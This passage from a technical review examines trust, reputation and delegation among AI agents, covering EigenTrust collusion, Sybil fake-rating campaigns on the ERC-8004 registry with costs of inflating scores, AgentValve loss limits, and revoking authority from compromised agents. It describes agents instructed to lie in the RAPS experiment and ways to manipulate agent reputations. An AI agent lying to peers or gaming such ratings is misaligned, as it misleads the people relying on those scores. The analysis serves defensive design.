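*m* = 0.85 × 0.05 × (1 − *m*).

Then 1.0425*m* = 0.0425, so *m* is about 0.04. Refusing to recommend outsiders therefore multiplies the colluders' share by more than five, even though their work is no better. The 22% is the group's total share, so adding members doesn't raise it unless they attract more trust from honest agents.

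The restart probability determines how much the trap is worth:

| *a* | Colluders keep their trust | Colluders pass it back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 4.8% |
| 0.05 | 49% | 4.5% |
| 0.15 | 22% | 4.1% |
| 0.30 | 10% | 3.4% |
| 0.50 | 5% | 2.4% |

A high *a* makes the ratings matter less. The walker follows between five and six recommendations on average before restarting when *a* is 0.15, but only one when it is 0.5. At 0.5, half of all trust goes directly to the agents in *p*, however they behave, and a good agent that they have never dealt with receives very little.

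The choice of *p* matters just as much. If a fraction *q* of the restarts lands on colluders, their share becomes (0.0425 + 0.15*q*) / 0.1925. If *p* contains three equally weighted agents and one is a colluder, the colluders' share rises from 22% to 48%. Spreading *p* evenly over all agents avoids having to choose which ones to trust in advance, but it lets an attacker collect more restarts by registering more names. Kamvar and colleagues recommend choosing very few pre-trusted agents and leave the question of how to choose them to others.

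In simulated file-sharing networks of roughly a hundred peers, EigenTrust cut the share of downloads that were fake from about 87% to about 10% when 40% of the peers colluded and supplied only fake files. Honest peers' mistakes would have made 5% fake anyway. The colluders did better against EigenTrust by mixing in some real files. They were most effective when they supplied real files half the time, which made 28% of downloads fake.

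Colluders needed even fewer real uploads when they divided the work. Some, called "spies", supplied only real files, earned trust, and gave it all to partners who supplied only fakes. They needed about 400 real uploads to get 5,000 fake downloads, compared with more than 1,000 under the mixed strategy. The spies never cheated a customer, so their own records stayed clean, but the separate record for recommendations would reveal them.

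Kamvar and colleagues report that EigenTrust worked even when 70% of peers were malicious, but this assumes that the scores are calculated correctly. In their design, several peers calculate each score and settle disagreements by majority vote. They acknowledge that a group making up over 40% of the network could influence the result.

In their simulations, a lucky lead could also give one agent almost all the work. When peers in a network of 20 honest peers always downloaded from the highest-scoring peer, one peer took over almost all the traffic it could serve, and it was a different peer in each run. Choosing peers with probabilities proportional to their scores, and reserving 10% of choices for peers with a score of zero, spread the work without letting more fake files through.

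### Why distrust doesn't multiply

EigenTrust discards T's bad experience with X, although a warning about X might be the most useful thing T could pass on. Guha, Kumar and colleagues (2004) tried to use such warnings in *Propagation of Trust and Distrust*. Their data came from Epinions, a product-review site whose users could mark each other as trusted or distrusted. The data covered about 130,000 users and 840,000 marks, 85% of which were trust.

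The obvious method, which is to write trust as +1 and distrust as −1 and multiply along the chain, works only for some kinds of distrust. If T distrusts F and F distrusts C, the product is +1, so T should trust C. That makes sense if F's interests are opposed to T's. But the product is also +1 if T distrusts F for being a poor judge with low standards, and in that case F's bad opinion of C gives T more reason to avoid C. A cheat could also exploit the rule to make T trust the cheat's partner, by having an agent that T already distrusts denounce that partner.

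Cycles make things worse. Suppose T trusts F, F trusts C, and C distrusts T. The product around the loop is −1, so T concludes that it should distrust itself. One more step makes it distrust F too, which it originally said it trusted. Guha and colleagues point out that repeated multiplication can eventually overwhelm what a user actually said. The random walk also fails, since a walker can't move with a negative probability.

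Their best solution was to pass trust along many steps but distrust only one. T collects the opinions of everyone it trusts, directly or through others, and accepts their warnings, but ignores everything that distrusted agents say about others. The discounting rule of subjective logic has the same effect, because H's disbelief in C passes to T, while T's disbelief in a recommender becomes uncertainty about whomever it recommends.

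Guha and colleagues hid one trust or distrust mark at a time and tried to predict it from the rest. They tested 81 combinations of methods on 3,250 hidden marks. The table gives error rates for the combination that did best overall, under different treatments of distrust. The balanced set has equal numbers of trust and distrust marks.

| Method | Error, all hidden marks | Error, balanced set |
|---|---|---|
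| Always guess "trust" | 15% | 50% |
| Pass on trust only | 7.7% | 18.0% |
| Pass distrust one step | 6.4% | 14.7% |
| Pass distrust any number of steps | 7.9% | 18.0% |

The gains look small partly because every method consulted the user's own list of trusted and distrusted people to make its final decision. With a cruder cut-off that ignored this list, passing on trust alone was no better than guessing on the balanced set, while one-step distrust was wrong about 25% of the time. When distrust could pass any number of steps, one version that followed only direct chains was wrong on 36.5% of all hidden marks, more than twice the error from always guessing "trust".

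Besides chains, shared trust was useful evidence. If two users trust some of the same people, each may also trust the rest of the people the other trusts. With one-step distrust, this inference alone had an error of 6.6%, nearly as low as the best mixture's.

All of this measures how well a method predicts whom people say they trust, so predicting that people trust a popular fraud would count as correct. In *A Novel Approach to Propagating Distrust*, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues still found it hard to model distrust in a way that was both logically consistent and psychologically plausible.

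### TrustFlow: a reputation for each topic

EigenTrust gives an agent one score for everything, which ignores Jøsang's condition about scope. *TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) proposes a version for AI agents in which each reputation is a vector, or list of numbers. The vector's direction represents the agent's areas of expertise, and its magnitude represents how much trust the agent has accumulated. A language model converts the text of each interaction into a vector of the same kind, and a search ranks agents by how well their reputations match the query.

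Write *R*ᵢ for agent *i*'s reputation and *e*ᵢⱼ for the topic of its dealings with agent *j*. The update is

new *R*ⱼ = α × Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ *f*(*R*ᵢ, *e*ᵢⱼ) + (1 − α) × *B*ⱼ + *X*ⱼ.

The weights *w*ᵢⱼ divide up each agent's endorsements, like the rows of EigenTrust's matrix, and α is 0.85. *B*ⱼ is a starting profile and *X*ⱼ is evidence from outside the network. The new part is *f*, which filters trust by topic. In one version, *f* passes on only the part of the sender's reputation that points in the direction of the task. Suppose F has a reputation of 0.9 in flights and 0.1 in law. F can pass on up to 0.9 to a price checker it hires, but at most 0.1 to a legal agent, and all of that 0.1 counts towards law.

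The starting profile is a weak point. EigenTrust's *p* gives more weight to agents that somebody chose to trust, whereas *B*ⱼ comes from the agent's own public content, weighted by quality and engagement. Seliuchenko argues that fake agents with little content can't accumulate much reputation, but a language model can easily produce plenty of content, so this protection depends heavily on the quality scores.

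Seliuchenko sketches a proof that the scores always converge to a single solution when α is below 1. The argument has a gap for one of his five filters, which passes on the sender's whole profile, scaled by how well it matches the task. Because the scaling factor changes with the profile, a small difference between two profiles can grow by up to about 15% in one step. Convergence is still guaranteed at α = 0.85, but not above about 0.87.

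A second result covers complaints, which are treated as negative links with weight β. The scores are guaranteed to converge if α(1 + β) is less than 1, so at α = 0.85 the guarantee holds only if complaints weigh less than about 18% as much as endorsements. In a test with β at 0.15, flagging two malicious agents cut their reputations by 60 to 66%.

The experiments were small. Seliuchenko created 50 agents in eight fields, ran ten searches, and measured what share of the top five results came from the right field. The baseline was 78%. Four kinds of attack, including fake endorsements and a ring of agents endorsing each other, never lowered it by more than four percentage points. But ten searches return only 50 results, so a four-point drop means just two fewer results from the right field.

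The measure also counts a dishonest finance agent as a correct answer to a finance query, which may be why a ring of five colluding finance agents appeared to improve the results by two points. The malicious agents' ranking in the bottom 30% by reputation is more reassuring. Seliuchenko compares TrustFlow with EigenTrust and PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, only in theory, without running them on the same agents.

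### Adding witnesses' evidence to one's own

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*, take the opposite approach and use no global score. In their system, RAPS, agents solve a problem together without an orchestrator. Each message goes to agents whose declared roles match its content, and each sender avoids peers it considers unreliable.

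To judge a peer, an agent keeps three beta scores: one for its own experience of the peer's work, one for the peer's honesty as a witness, and one for its overall reputation. A language model acting as a "watchdog" checks each message from the peer and marks it as acceptable or not. The agent can then ask witnesses for their records. If H has seen C do *r*ₕ good jobs and *s*ₕ bad ones, F updates its own counts to

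*r* + ω*r*ₕ and *s* + ω*s*ₕ,

with ω between 0 and 1. (RAPS actually counts misbehaviour, so a low score is good, but the arithmetic is the same.) Suppose F has seen two good jobs and two bad ones, which gives C a score of 0.5. H reports nine good and one bad. With ω = 0.2 the score rises to 0.6, and with H's evidence at full weight it would rise to 0.75.

Li and colleagues intend the discount to stop witnesses from overwhelming direct experience, but it can't do so by itself. F may ask H again after every message from C, and the formula adds H's whole record each time. Li and colleagues' forgetting factor of 0.9 limits any record to the equivalent of ten jobs. With ω = 0.1, a witness with a full record adds one job's worth of evidence per round, as much as F's own observation, so ten such witnesses would add ten times as much as F.

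A second safeguard compares each report with what F already believes. If they differ by too many standard deviations, F ignores the report and lowers its trust in the witness, unless it already trusts the witness. This blocks crude lies but can also block true reports that are surprising. Suppose F has seen 48 honest price checks from C, and H truthfully reports that C cheated it five times out of five. Ignoring forgetting, the two records are 6.7 standard deviations apart. F would probably reject the warning and trust H less, so an agent that treats some customers better than others could escape notice.

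Li and colleagues gave five agents 153 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and instructed some of them to lie. With three liars, RAPS answered 83.0% correctly, compared with 33.3% when its reputation layer was switched off and between 15% and 32% for rival systems. With no liars, RAPS scored 88.2% with the reputation layer and 86.9% without it.

The watchdog probably accounts for most of the benefit, since a model that can recognise a wrong answer doesn't need other agents' reports about the agent that gave it. Li and colleagues removed the whole reputation layer but never the witnesses alone, and their published pseudocode has no step for consulting witnesses. The lying agents gave misleading answers to the questions, but the experiment did not test what happens when agents lie about each other.

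## Fake identities and bought feedback

RAPS, EigenTrust and the beta score can all give ten witnesses more influence than one. An attacker can exploit this by registering ten names and writing every report itself. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party secretly controls many identities.

### Telling one attacker from many agents

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked whether computers that know each other only through messages can rule out one machine posing as several. A computer that hears from two strangers can be sure they are separate machines only if they do something that one machine couldn't do alone. For example, it could send each of them a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer a minute to solve, and demand both answers when the minute is up.

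Douceur proved that such tests leave four openings:

- An attacker with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as 1,000 participants.
- If T tests newcomers one after another, an attacker with one ordinary computer can pass any number of times.
- If T also accepts anyone whom 20 accepted identities vouch for, an attacker who gets 20 identities accepted can vouch for as many more as it likes.
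- If 100 honest participants run their tests at different times and 20 vouchers are enough, even the weakest attacker can get five identities, by showing a different one to each group of 20.

Preventing fake identities without a central authority would require all participants to have nearly equal resources. They would also have to test every identity simultaneously and accept one only if more participants vouched for it than there are attackers. Douceur thought this unrealistic for a large network, and it is no more realistic for AI agents, whose operators can rent computing power by the hour.

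The alternative is an authority that gives each participant one identity. Some systems depend on such an authority implicitly. Douceur's example is a storage network that identified computers partly by their internet addresses, so it relied on whoever assigns those addresses. An explicit authority takes a lot of work to run. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, somebody has to check by hand or in person that nobody gets two certificates, and has to find and revoke lost or stolen ones.

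### Why treating all identities alike fails

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that any symmetric reputation system is open to Sybil attacks, which rules out a large class of formulas for making extra identities useless when nobody can count the real participants. In Traupman's summary of the result, a system is symmetric if relabelling the participants leaves their reputations unchanged, so a score depends only on the pattern of ratings, not on whose ratings they are.

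Suppose a market has six agents. One of them, X, is a cheat, and another, F, has the best score. X registers six new names and has them rate each other exactly as the original six did. The record now contains two identical networks, though no honest agent has rated any of the fakes. A reputation formula that ignores names must give the fake F the same score as the real one, so X controls an agent tied for first place.

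The argument assumes that identities are free, that fakes can rate each other as they please, and that the score depends only on the ratings. It doesn't apply to a formula that gives everyone the same score, which would be useless.

A beta score that adds up all of an agent's ratings is symmetric. EigenTrust is also symmetric when its restarts are spread evenly over all agents, but not when they go to a few agents chosen in advance. Some choice of starting point like this is necessary but not sufficient, because colluders could still inflate their share of EigenTrust's scores by refusing to recommend outsiders.

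### What ERC-8004 records

The ERC-8004 standard lets whoever reads the ratings choose the starting point. It defines three registries that run as programs on a blockchain, a public ledger that anyone can read and no one can change unnoticed.

The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services. The Reputation Registry stores ratings, each with a number, up to two tags naming what the number measures, and an optional link to a file that may contain proof of payment. The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, such as a validator rerunning the job.

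The rules for leaving a rating became looser over time. The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required an agent to authorise a client before the client could leave feedback, and kept the ratings off the blockchain. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, still required authorisation and stored a score from 0 to 100 in the registry. The contracts now in use have dropped both the authorisation requirement and the 0-to-100 limit. Anyone except the agent's owner and authorised operators can submit any number between −10³⁸ and 10³⁸. Authorisation would not have stopped a determined cheat, since an agent could have authorised only its own fake customers.

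### Three blockchains, measured

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May. The Validation Registry was not yet running on any of the three blockchains.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
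| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings without evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as possible Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of pushing an agent's score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an average rating must meet to be reliable, and found that the registry met none of them.

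**The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale.** Developers choose their own tags, and some use the rating's number for stars, others for yes-or-no answers, response times or dollars of revenue. On Base, 732 ratings tagged "revenues" averaged about 1,640. Even ratings with the same tag can use different scales. Half of the 19 Ethereum ratings tagged "review" were 4 or lower, but a quarter were 86 or higher, presumably because some reviewers scored out of 5 and others out of 100.

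**A few hostile ratings must not be able to move an agent's score at will.** On the registry, a single rating can do this because rating values have almost no limits. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero.

**Each rating must come from a real interaction.** Almost none of the ratings linked to a proof of payment or a record of a task, but work may still have taken place. One participant in the forum discussion *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* suggested that the blockchain may show only sparse traces of richer dealings elsewhere. Xiong and colleagues therefore also checked the reviewers' accounts on Base and found that 93.8% had never sent a payment of the kind used by x402, a common payment system for agents. That figure would include customers who used free services or paid some other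 way.

**Manipulating the score must cost more than it can earn.** On Base, the median agent with traceable income had received $0.70, which is 259 times the median cost of an attack. That ratio is alarming, but the sums are tiny. Xiong and colleagues did not investigate whether manipulated scores cost anyone money.

### How few ratings it takes

Suppose C has ten ratings that average 85, and a buyer will only hire agents that average 90 or more. To lift an average from *m* to a target τ with one extra rating, an attacker needs a rating of

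(*n* + 1)τ − *nm*,

where *n* is the number of existing ratings. For C this is 11 × 90 − 10 × 85 = 140. If the registry rejected anything above 100, the attacker would instead need

*n*(τ − *m*) / (100 − τ)

ratings of 100, which is 10 × 5 / 10 = 5. The number grows only in proportion to *n*, so an agent with 100 ratings averaging 85 needs 50 fakes. On Base these would cost about 14 cents.

Xiong and colleagues recommend a median or a trimmed mean instead, along with fixed limits for each tag. The next table compares the mean and median when C's ten ratings are three 80s, four 85s and three 90s.

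| Ratings added to C's ten | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 85 |
| One of 140 | 90 | 85 |
| Five of 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Eleven of 100 | 92.9 | 100 |

The median ignores the single absurd rating, but it does no better than the mean against five plausible ones. Once the fakes outnumber the honest ratings, it does worse, because the attacker then decides the median. The mean has a breakdown point of zero, and the median has one of 50%. This makes the median a great improvement if identities are scarce, but eleven ratings on Base cost three cents.

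Limiting how much each reviewer can contribute would stop the crudest attacks. One reviewer on Base, for example, rated the same agent 1,181 times. But the limit has to apply to whoever controls the accounts, since an attacker can easily post each rating from a different account.

### Following the money

Xiong and colleagues looked at who first funded the accounts to find out who controls them. Someone has to send a new account a little of the blockchain's own currency before it can pay the fee for its first rating. If one account funded two reviewers, directly or through a chain of other accounts, the researchers put both in the same group. They also matched funders across the three blockchains.

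This method can flag innocent reviewers who share a funder. A cryptocurrency exchange may pay thousands of unrelated customers from one account, and a company that helps people set up agents may give each of them a little starting money. The researchers excluded funders that were smart contracts (programs on the blockchain), but exchanges often pay from ordinary accounts. They describe the groups as "candidate" campaigns and give no false-positive rate.

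It can also miss guilty ones. On Base, one operator funded 80 reviewer accounts through a smart contract, so the rule against contracts would leave them out. Each account gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 of the 80 made no further transactions. The researchers found this group only by tracing the contract's transactions back to the operator.

The reviewers' behaviour suggests that many of the flags are right. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the total. On Base, 41% of the rated agents had no link to a registration file, so customers couldn't learn from the registry what those agents offered. Independent customers would be unlikely to produce either pattern.

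However, automated ratings are not always favorable. Nearly three-quarters of those 21,863 ratings were exactly 70. For agents on BNB Smart Chain that also had unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings typically lowered the score, by a median of 9 points. Some of this activity could be testing, or an attempt to make the market look busy.

The ratings on Ethereum look more like deliberate promotion. Flagged reviewers had rated 26% of all rated agents there, but 81% of those with a valid file and a working service listing, which are the agents a customer would be most likely to hire. Where these agents also had unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised their scores by a median of 16 points.

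### The designers' answer

The standard's designers did not intend a raw average to decide whom to trust. In the Ethereum draft, they warned that Sybil attacks could inflate the reputation of fake agents, and they expected other companies to build systems for judging the reviewers. One post in the standard's discussion thread, also titled *ERC-8004*, explains that people will always combine many ratings, weighted by who gave them, and that this is hard to do on a blockchain. The deployed contract therefore calculates an average only if the caller supplies a list of reviewers to include.

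Some of these outside systems exist. QuickNode, which runs an online directory of the registered agents, publishes its own score for each one. The score is a weighted average of feedback, validation, Sybil resistance and reliability.

This is a reasonable defence of the standard, and the public record made the measurements possible. The defence also fits the mathematics, because a list of trusted reviewers provides the starting point that a symmetric score lacks. But a buyer new to the market has no such list, and needs the registry more than anyone. Xiong and colleagues object that the expected system for rating reviewers has not appeared, and that outside services still start from the same cheap, unverified ratings. On Base, a service that filtered out every flagged reviewer would have no ratings left for about 87% of the rated agents.

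### Limiting the loss instead of counting the fakes

Another approach lets the fakes exist but limits how much they can take. Each agent puts a capacity on its link to another agent, which is the most money it is willing to have at risk through that agent. A buyer can pay a seller only if enough unused capacity connects them. In this invented example, X has registered 10,000 fake sellers:

```
T --€500--> F --€50--> X --€1,000,000--> 10,000 fake sellers
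T --€100--> H --€30--> X
```

Every path from an honest agent to a fake one uses F's link to X or H's link to X. Together these links can carry €80, so the honest agents can have no more than €80 at risk at any moment. The limit stays at €80 even if X registers another million sellers and gives them unlimited capacity among themselves. The links that cross from one side to the other are called a cut, and the flow between two agents can't exceed the capacity of any cut that separates them.

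Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, apply this idea to payments between AI agents, building on Bazaar, an earlier design for online marketplaces. Say T wants to pay €40 to one of X's sellers:

1. T finds a path through F and X with at least €40 unused on every link. If no single path is wide enough, T can split the payment over several.
2. A smart contract checks the path, sends the €40 to the seller, and reserves €40 on each link. F's link to X now has only €10 free, so two payments can't rely on the same capacity.
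3. T reports on the result. If T is satisfied, the contract releases the reserved capacity and adds a new direct link of €40 from T to the seller. If T complains, the reserved capacity disappears for good. If T says nothing before a deadline, the contract releases it and adds no new link.

A complaint reduces how much the next victim can lose, but it doesn't get T's money back. It also reduces T's capacity towards F, whose link to X made the payment possible.

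A dishonest buyer could destroy capacity that honest agents need by buying from them and complaining every time. It must first have paid honest sellers who satisfied it, because only those payments create links from the attacker into the honest part of the network. If a path can have at most *H* links, each euro the attacker pays to honest agents can destroy at most *H* − 1 euros of capacity between honest agents, or €9 if the limit is ten links.

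### Testing AgentValve

Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 agents and 1,628 links from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. They marked five regions as dishonest and added up to 10,000 fake identities to each. They compared AgentValve with a policy that counted positive ratings and another that added up the reported value of past deals. With 10,000 fakes, both of these policies authorised 10,000 times as much money as with one fake. Under AgentValve, the amount stayed at the capacity of the links leading into the region.

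That result was guaranteed because all the fakes were added behind a fixed cut. The experiment confirms that the software follows the theory, but it doesn't show how hard it would be for a clever attacker to persuade honest agents to extend more capacity, which is what matters in practice.

The network also blocked many ordinary payments. Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 possible payments of roughly $12 or less and found that 44 would have failed whatever the path limits, because the links were too few or too small. AgentValve allowed 50 of the 100 when it could use up to eight paths of at most ten links each. In an artificial network of 8,192 agents with more links, it allowed all 100 under the same limits. A young market would therefore need long paths to work at all, but longer paths also let false complaints do more damage.

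The fee would matter for small jobs. Processing a payment over a single direct link costs about $0.04 to $0.21, roughly three times the cost of an ordinary transfer of the same kind. The fee is negligible for a €280 flight, but it could take a large share of the $0.70 that the median paid agent on Base had earned in total.

### The trusted starting points

All first links in AgentValve come from "TrustRoots", agents that the system assumes are honest, like EigenTrust's pre-trusted agents. A new seller pays a non-refundable fee to get capacity from a TrustRoot, and a new buyer can make its first payment through one. If a TrustRoot is dishonest, the guarantee no longer covers newcomers who rely on it. AgentValve avoids Cheng and Friedman's result in the usual way, by not treating all identities alike, but somebody still has to choose which agents to trust first.

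The entry fee buys an equal amount of capacity, so an attacker who pays €100 gets €100 of capacity, whether it uses one name or 10,000. If it uses that capacity to cheat once, it only gets its money back.

The €80 limit in the example applies at any one moment, so X can take more over time if the victims don't notice. If nobody complains before the deadline, the contract restores the capacity and X can use it again. With a deadline of one week, X could take €80 a week, or €4,160 a year, without exceeding the limit. Buyers of plausible but wrong answers from a language model may well not notice in time. Satisfied buyers also raise the limit, which leaves room for on-off attacks.

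### Payment proofs, stakes and proof of personhood

Other defences try to make each fake rating more expensive. Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to a real payment or a verified task. Nobody currently checks the payment proofs that reviewers attach. On Base, Xiong and colleagues flagged 92.6% of the ratings with a payment proof, the same share as for ratings with no evidence.

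Checking the proofs would remove few of the flagged ratings. Of the 770 Base ratings with a payment proof, 668 referred to a real payment into a shared escrow account. Since 713 of the 770 were flagged, at least 611 flagged ratings came with a real payment. Either the funding test wrongly flagged many genuine customers, or the attackers were paying themselves. Paying oneself costs only the fees, so with fees of 5%, a fake €280 booking would cost €14. That is far more than a fraction of a cent, but it would be worth paying for a reputation that brings in a few real bookings. Under AgentValve, X gains nothing by paying its own sellers, because those payments add no capacity to the links from honest agents.

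A stake is a deposit that reviewers lose if they are caught lying, so its value depends on how often someone catches the lie. Suppose a false rating earns €280 if it succeeds, and the reviewer has a 10% chance of losing the stake and earning nothing. The stake must then exceed €2,520 to make lying unprofitable, because at that amount the expected gain (0.9 × €280) equals the expected loss (0.1 × €2,520). Few honest customers would deposit that much to review a price check. The warrants that Lei and colleagues tested likewise relied on buyers to challenge false claims. A contributor to the *ERC-8004* discussion also argues that a small bond with no way to settle disputes gives too little security for most uses.

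Proof of personhood ties an account to a distinct human being. It addresses the problem Douceur identified and requires the kind of authority he thought unavoidable. Like Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifiers, it would have to apply to an agent's operator rather than to each copy of the agent, and it need not reveal who the operator is. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* proposes adding credentials to ERC-8004 that let a reviewer leave feedback without exposing an account. A cryptographic marker would prevent anyone from using the same credential twice.

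People can still sell or rent out their credentials. If renting one costs $5, the eleven ratings that captured C's median would cost $55 instead of three cents. That would probably protect an agent that has earned $0.70, but not one that handles thousands of dollars a day. For large sums, limiting the loss looks safer than trying to make false ratings too expensive, provided that buyers can recognise fraud before the deadline.

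None of these measures prevents a seller from bribing real customers, whose identities, payments and, in AgentValve, links to honest agents are all genuine. AgentValve's guarantee still holds if one counts a bribed customer as dishonest, but the cut then includes all the capacity that honest agents have extended to that customer, so the possible loss is larger than it appeared.

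## Passing authority down a chain of delegation

A good reputation can get F hired, but F also needs permission to act. The traveller must give the travel agent T some authority over their money, and T must pass part of that authority on to F. If one of the agents turns out to be dishonest, the damage depends on how much authority it received and how quickly someone can take it back.

### From the traveller to the price checker

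A delegation credential is a digital record that permits its holder to do certain things on someone else's behalf. The issuer signs it with a secret key, so others can confirm who issued it and that nobody has changed it. For the flight to Oslo, the traveller signs a credential for T, T signs one for F, and F signs one for the price checker C. The terms here are invented.

| Holder | Permitted actions | Spending limit | Expires | Can pass authority on |
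|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | Search, reserve a seat, buy one Lisbon–Oslo ticket | €300 | 18:00 | Through two more agents |
| F | Search, reserve a seat | €20 | 14:00 | To one more agent |
| C | Look up one fare | €0 | 12:15 | No |

When C asks the airline for the fare, it presents all three credentials. The airline's server checks the signatures and expiry times, and checks that the holder of each credential signed the next one. It then permits only what every credential in the chain permits. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, write this rule as an intersection, which for C is

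authority of C ⊆ (traveller → T) ∩ (T → F) ∩ (F → C).

For spending limits, the intersection is the lowest limit in the chain. If F dishonestly wrote a limit of €500 into C's credential, C could still spend no more than F's €20. The rule that delegated authority may shrink along a chain but never grow is called attenuation.

Attenuation doesn't limit the total across several chains. If T gave F and the hotel agent H limits of €200 each, both limits would be below T's €300, but together the two agents could spend €400. F could also pay a €20 reservation fee thirty times if its limit applied to each payment separately. To prevent this, somebody has to keep a running total. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes one design, Bounded Agents, that tracks budgets and past actions over a whole session.

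In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) distinguish several kinds of delegation. Full delegation lets an agent do anything its user could do. Other kinds restrict the agent by scope, time, how often agents can pass the authority on, or a condition such as working only inside the company's network. In a group delegation, several parties must approve, so T might need two votes from the three-member panel before it could pay.

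According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the early proposals agree that a delegation chain should record every link, narrow authority at each one, apply to a particular task and leave evidence for auditors. The paper cautions that only a few sources share this view so far.

Results travel back up the chain. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, suggest that each agent check the work of the agent it hired and sign a report on it. C would sign its answer, F would check it and add a signed report, and T would receive both. T would then check F's own work and whether F had checked C properly. T wouldn't have to monitor C directly, which may be impossible if F keeps its suppliers secret.

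If the fare later turns out to be €340, the signatures show that the wrong number came from C, so the bad rating can go to C instead of T. But they don't show whether a fare is correct, so T still has to discount F's opinion of C like any other second-hand evidence, unless the report includes something T can check itself, such as a quote signed by the airline. Tomašev and colleagues propose dividing a task until someone can check each part, and only then delegating it.

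### Taking authority back

The simplest way to end a delegation is to let it expire. C's credential lasts only minutes, so a thief would have little time to use it. For longer jobs, an issuer must be able to revoke a credential early, and the revocation must reach every agent further down the chain.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a rule for which agents should lose authority when someone withdraws a single delegation. Suppose H has also hired C, using authority from the same traveller. If F withdraws its delegation, C should still be able to work for H. The rule lists every agent that the traveller's authority reaches, lists them again without the withdrawn link, and cancels authority only for the agents missing from the second list.

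A simpler rule that cancels every agent below the withdrawn link would also wrongly stop C's work for H. One that cancels agents only within a single company could leave C with authority it should have lost, if a different company runs C.

Liu and colleagues replayed 1,960 withdrawals of authority on recorded runs of LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. In 320 cases, the agent had a second valid source of authority. Their rule preserved it every time, while cancelling everything below the withdrawn link never did. Cancelling only within one company missed agents in all 880 cases where the effect should have crossed a company boundary. The recordings came from only 25 combinations of workflow and input, each run 20 times, so these counts are weak evidence of how often the problem arises in practice.

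The method adds fairly little overhead. In a network of 2,000 agents, it took about 2 milliseconds to find the affected agents and 464 milliseconds to check the signed proof. A service does this once per revocation, not every time an agent acts.

Liu and colleagues leave open how the news of a revocation reaches everyone. Until it does, an agent can go on using its old authority. They estimate the number of such actions as

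actions per second × (credential lifetime + delivery delay).

An agent that acts twice a second, with a 60-second credential and a 5-second delay, could act 130 times after the revocation. Another design, Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, requires regular proof that an agent's parent is still active and ends the agent's authority if the proofs stop. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) explains that this limits the "zombie window", the time an agent can still act after its parent has lost authority, if the assumptions about timing and keys hold.

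Work already under way is harder to stop. Reid and colleagues point out that a revocation must interrupt agents mid-task, so checking permissions only at the start isn't enough. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol that also covers actions that outside services accepted while the revocation was still spreading. But revoking T's credential won't recover the money if T has already bought a non-refundable ticket.

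### When the agent in the middle is compromised

Now suppose someone discovers that an attacker controls F. If F has authority through both T and H, both links have to be withdrawn, and the system has to evaluate the withdrawals together. If it checks each withdrawal as if the other link were still in place, F keeps its authority both times, and combining the two results cancels nothing. When Liu and colleagues withdrew two to four links at once in random networks, treating them separately left at least one agent with authority it should have lost in about 21% of cases.

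The 2026 designs differ in what they do to the agents on either side of F. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) builds its design on verifiable credentials, a standard format for signed claims that the holder can present to anyone.

| Design | Effect on C, below F | Effect on T, above F |
|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and Li | Loses access at its next check, unless another chain connects it to the traveller | Keeps its authority |
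| Liu and colleagues | Same, with a signed proof that other companies can check | Keeps its authority |
| Khan and Syed | Keeps its credential, but policy can narrow what it may do | Faces a new check on steps that depend on F |
| Ramil and colleagues | Not covered, since only humans delegate | The traveller can revoke T's permission |

Ibrahim and Li keep all current delegations in a central graph. An agent can open a document only if it is working in the right project and a chain of valid delegations connects it to a human who may open that document. They proved that every permission an agent receives meets these conditions. C no longer meets them once F's links are removed from the graph.

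Tests of the new system used simulated permission systems modelled on Google Drive and Slack. In the largest, with almost 800,000 recorded relationships, the median check took 6.8 milliseconds, up from 5.3 with the old system. The mean was 2.2 times as high, so a minority of checks became much slower. The test itself may explain some of the slowdown, because a fifth of the new system's operations changed the graph, while the old system only ran checks.

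Khan and Syed's method can restrict C without cancelling anything. In their example, when an agent further up the chain has trouble, C can no longer change data but can still read it. In the booking, C might keep looking up fares while T loses permission to pay for the flight F found. T's hotel booking would go ahead, because it doesn't depend on F. If a required report on F's condition is missing or out of date, the method refuses the action by default, which is safe but could block honest work whenever the monitoring fails.

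Narrowing authority this way seems sensible when a compromise is only suspected, because it is easy to reverse. Once a compromise is confirmed, cutting the links is safer. Khan and Syed give worked examples but no measurements. They also rely on an outside monitor to notice the compromise, so finding and quarantining a bad agent remains a separate problem.

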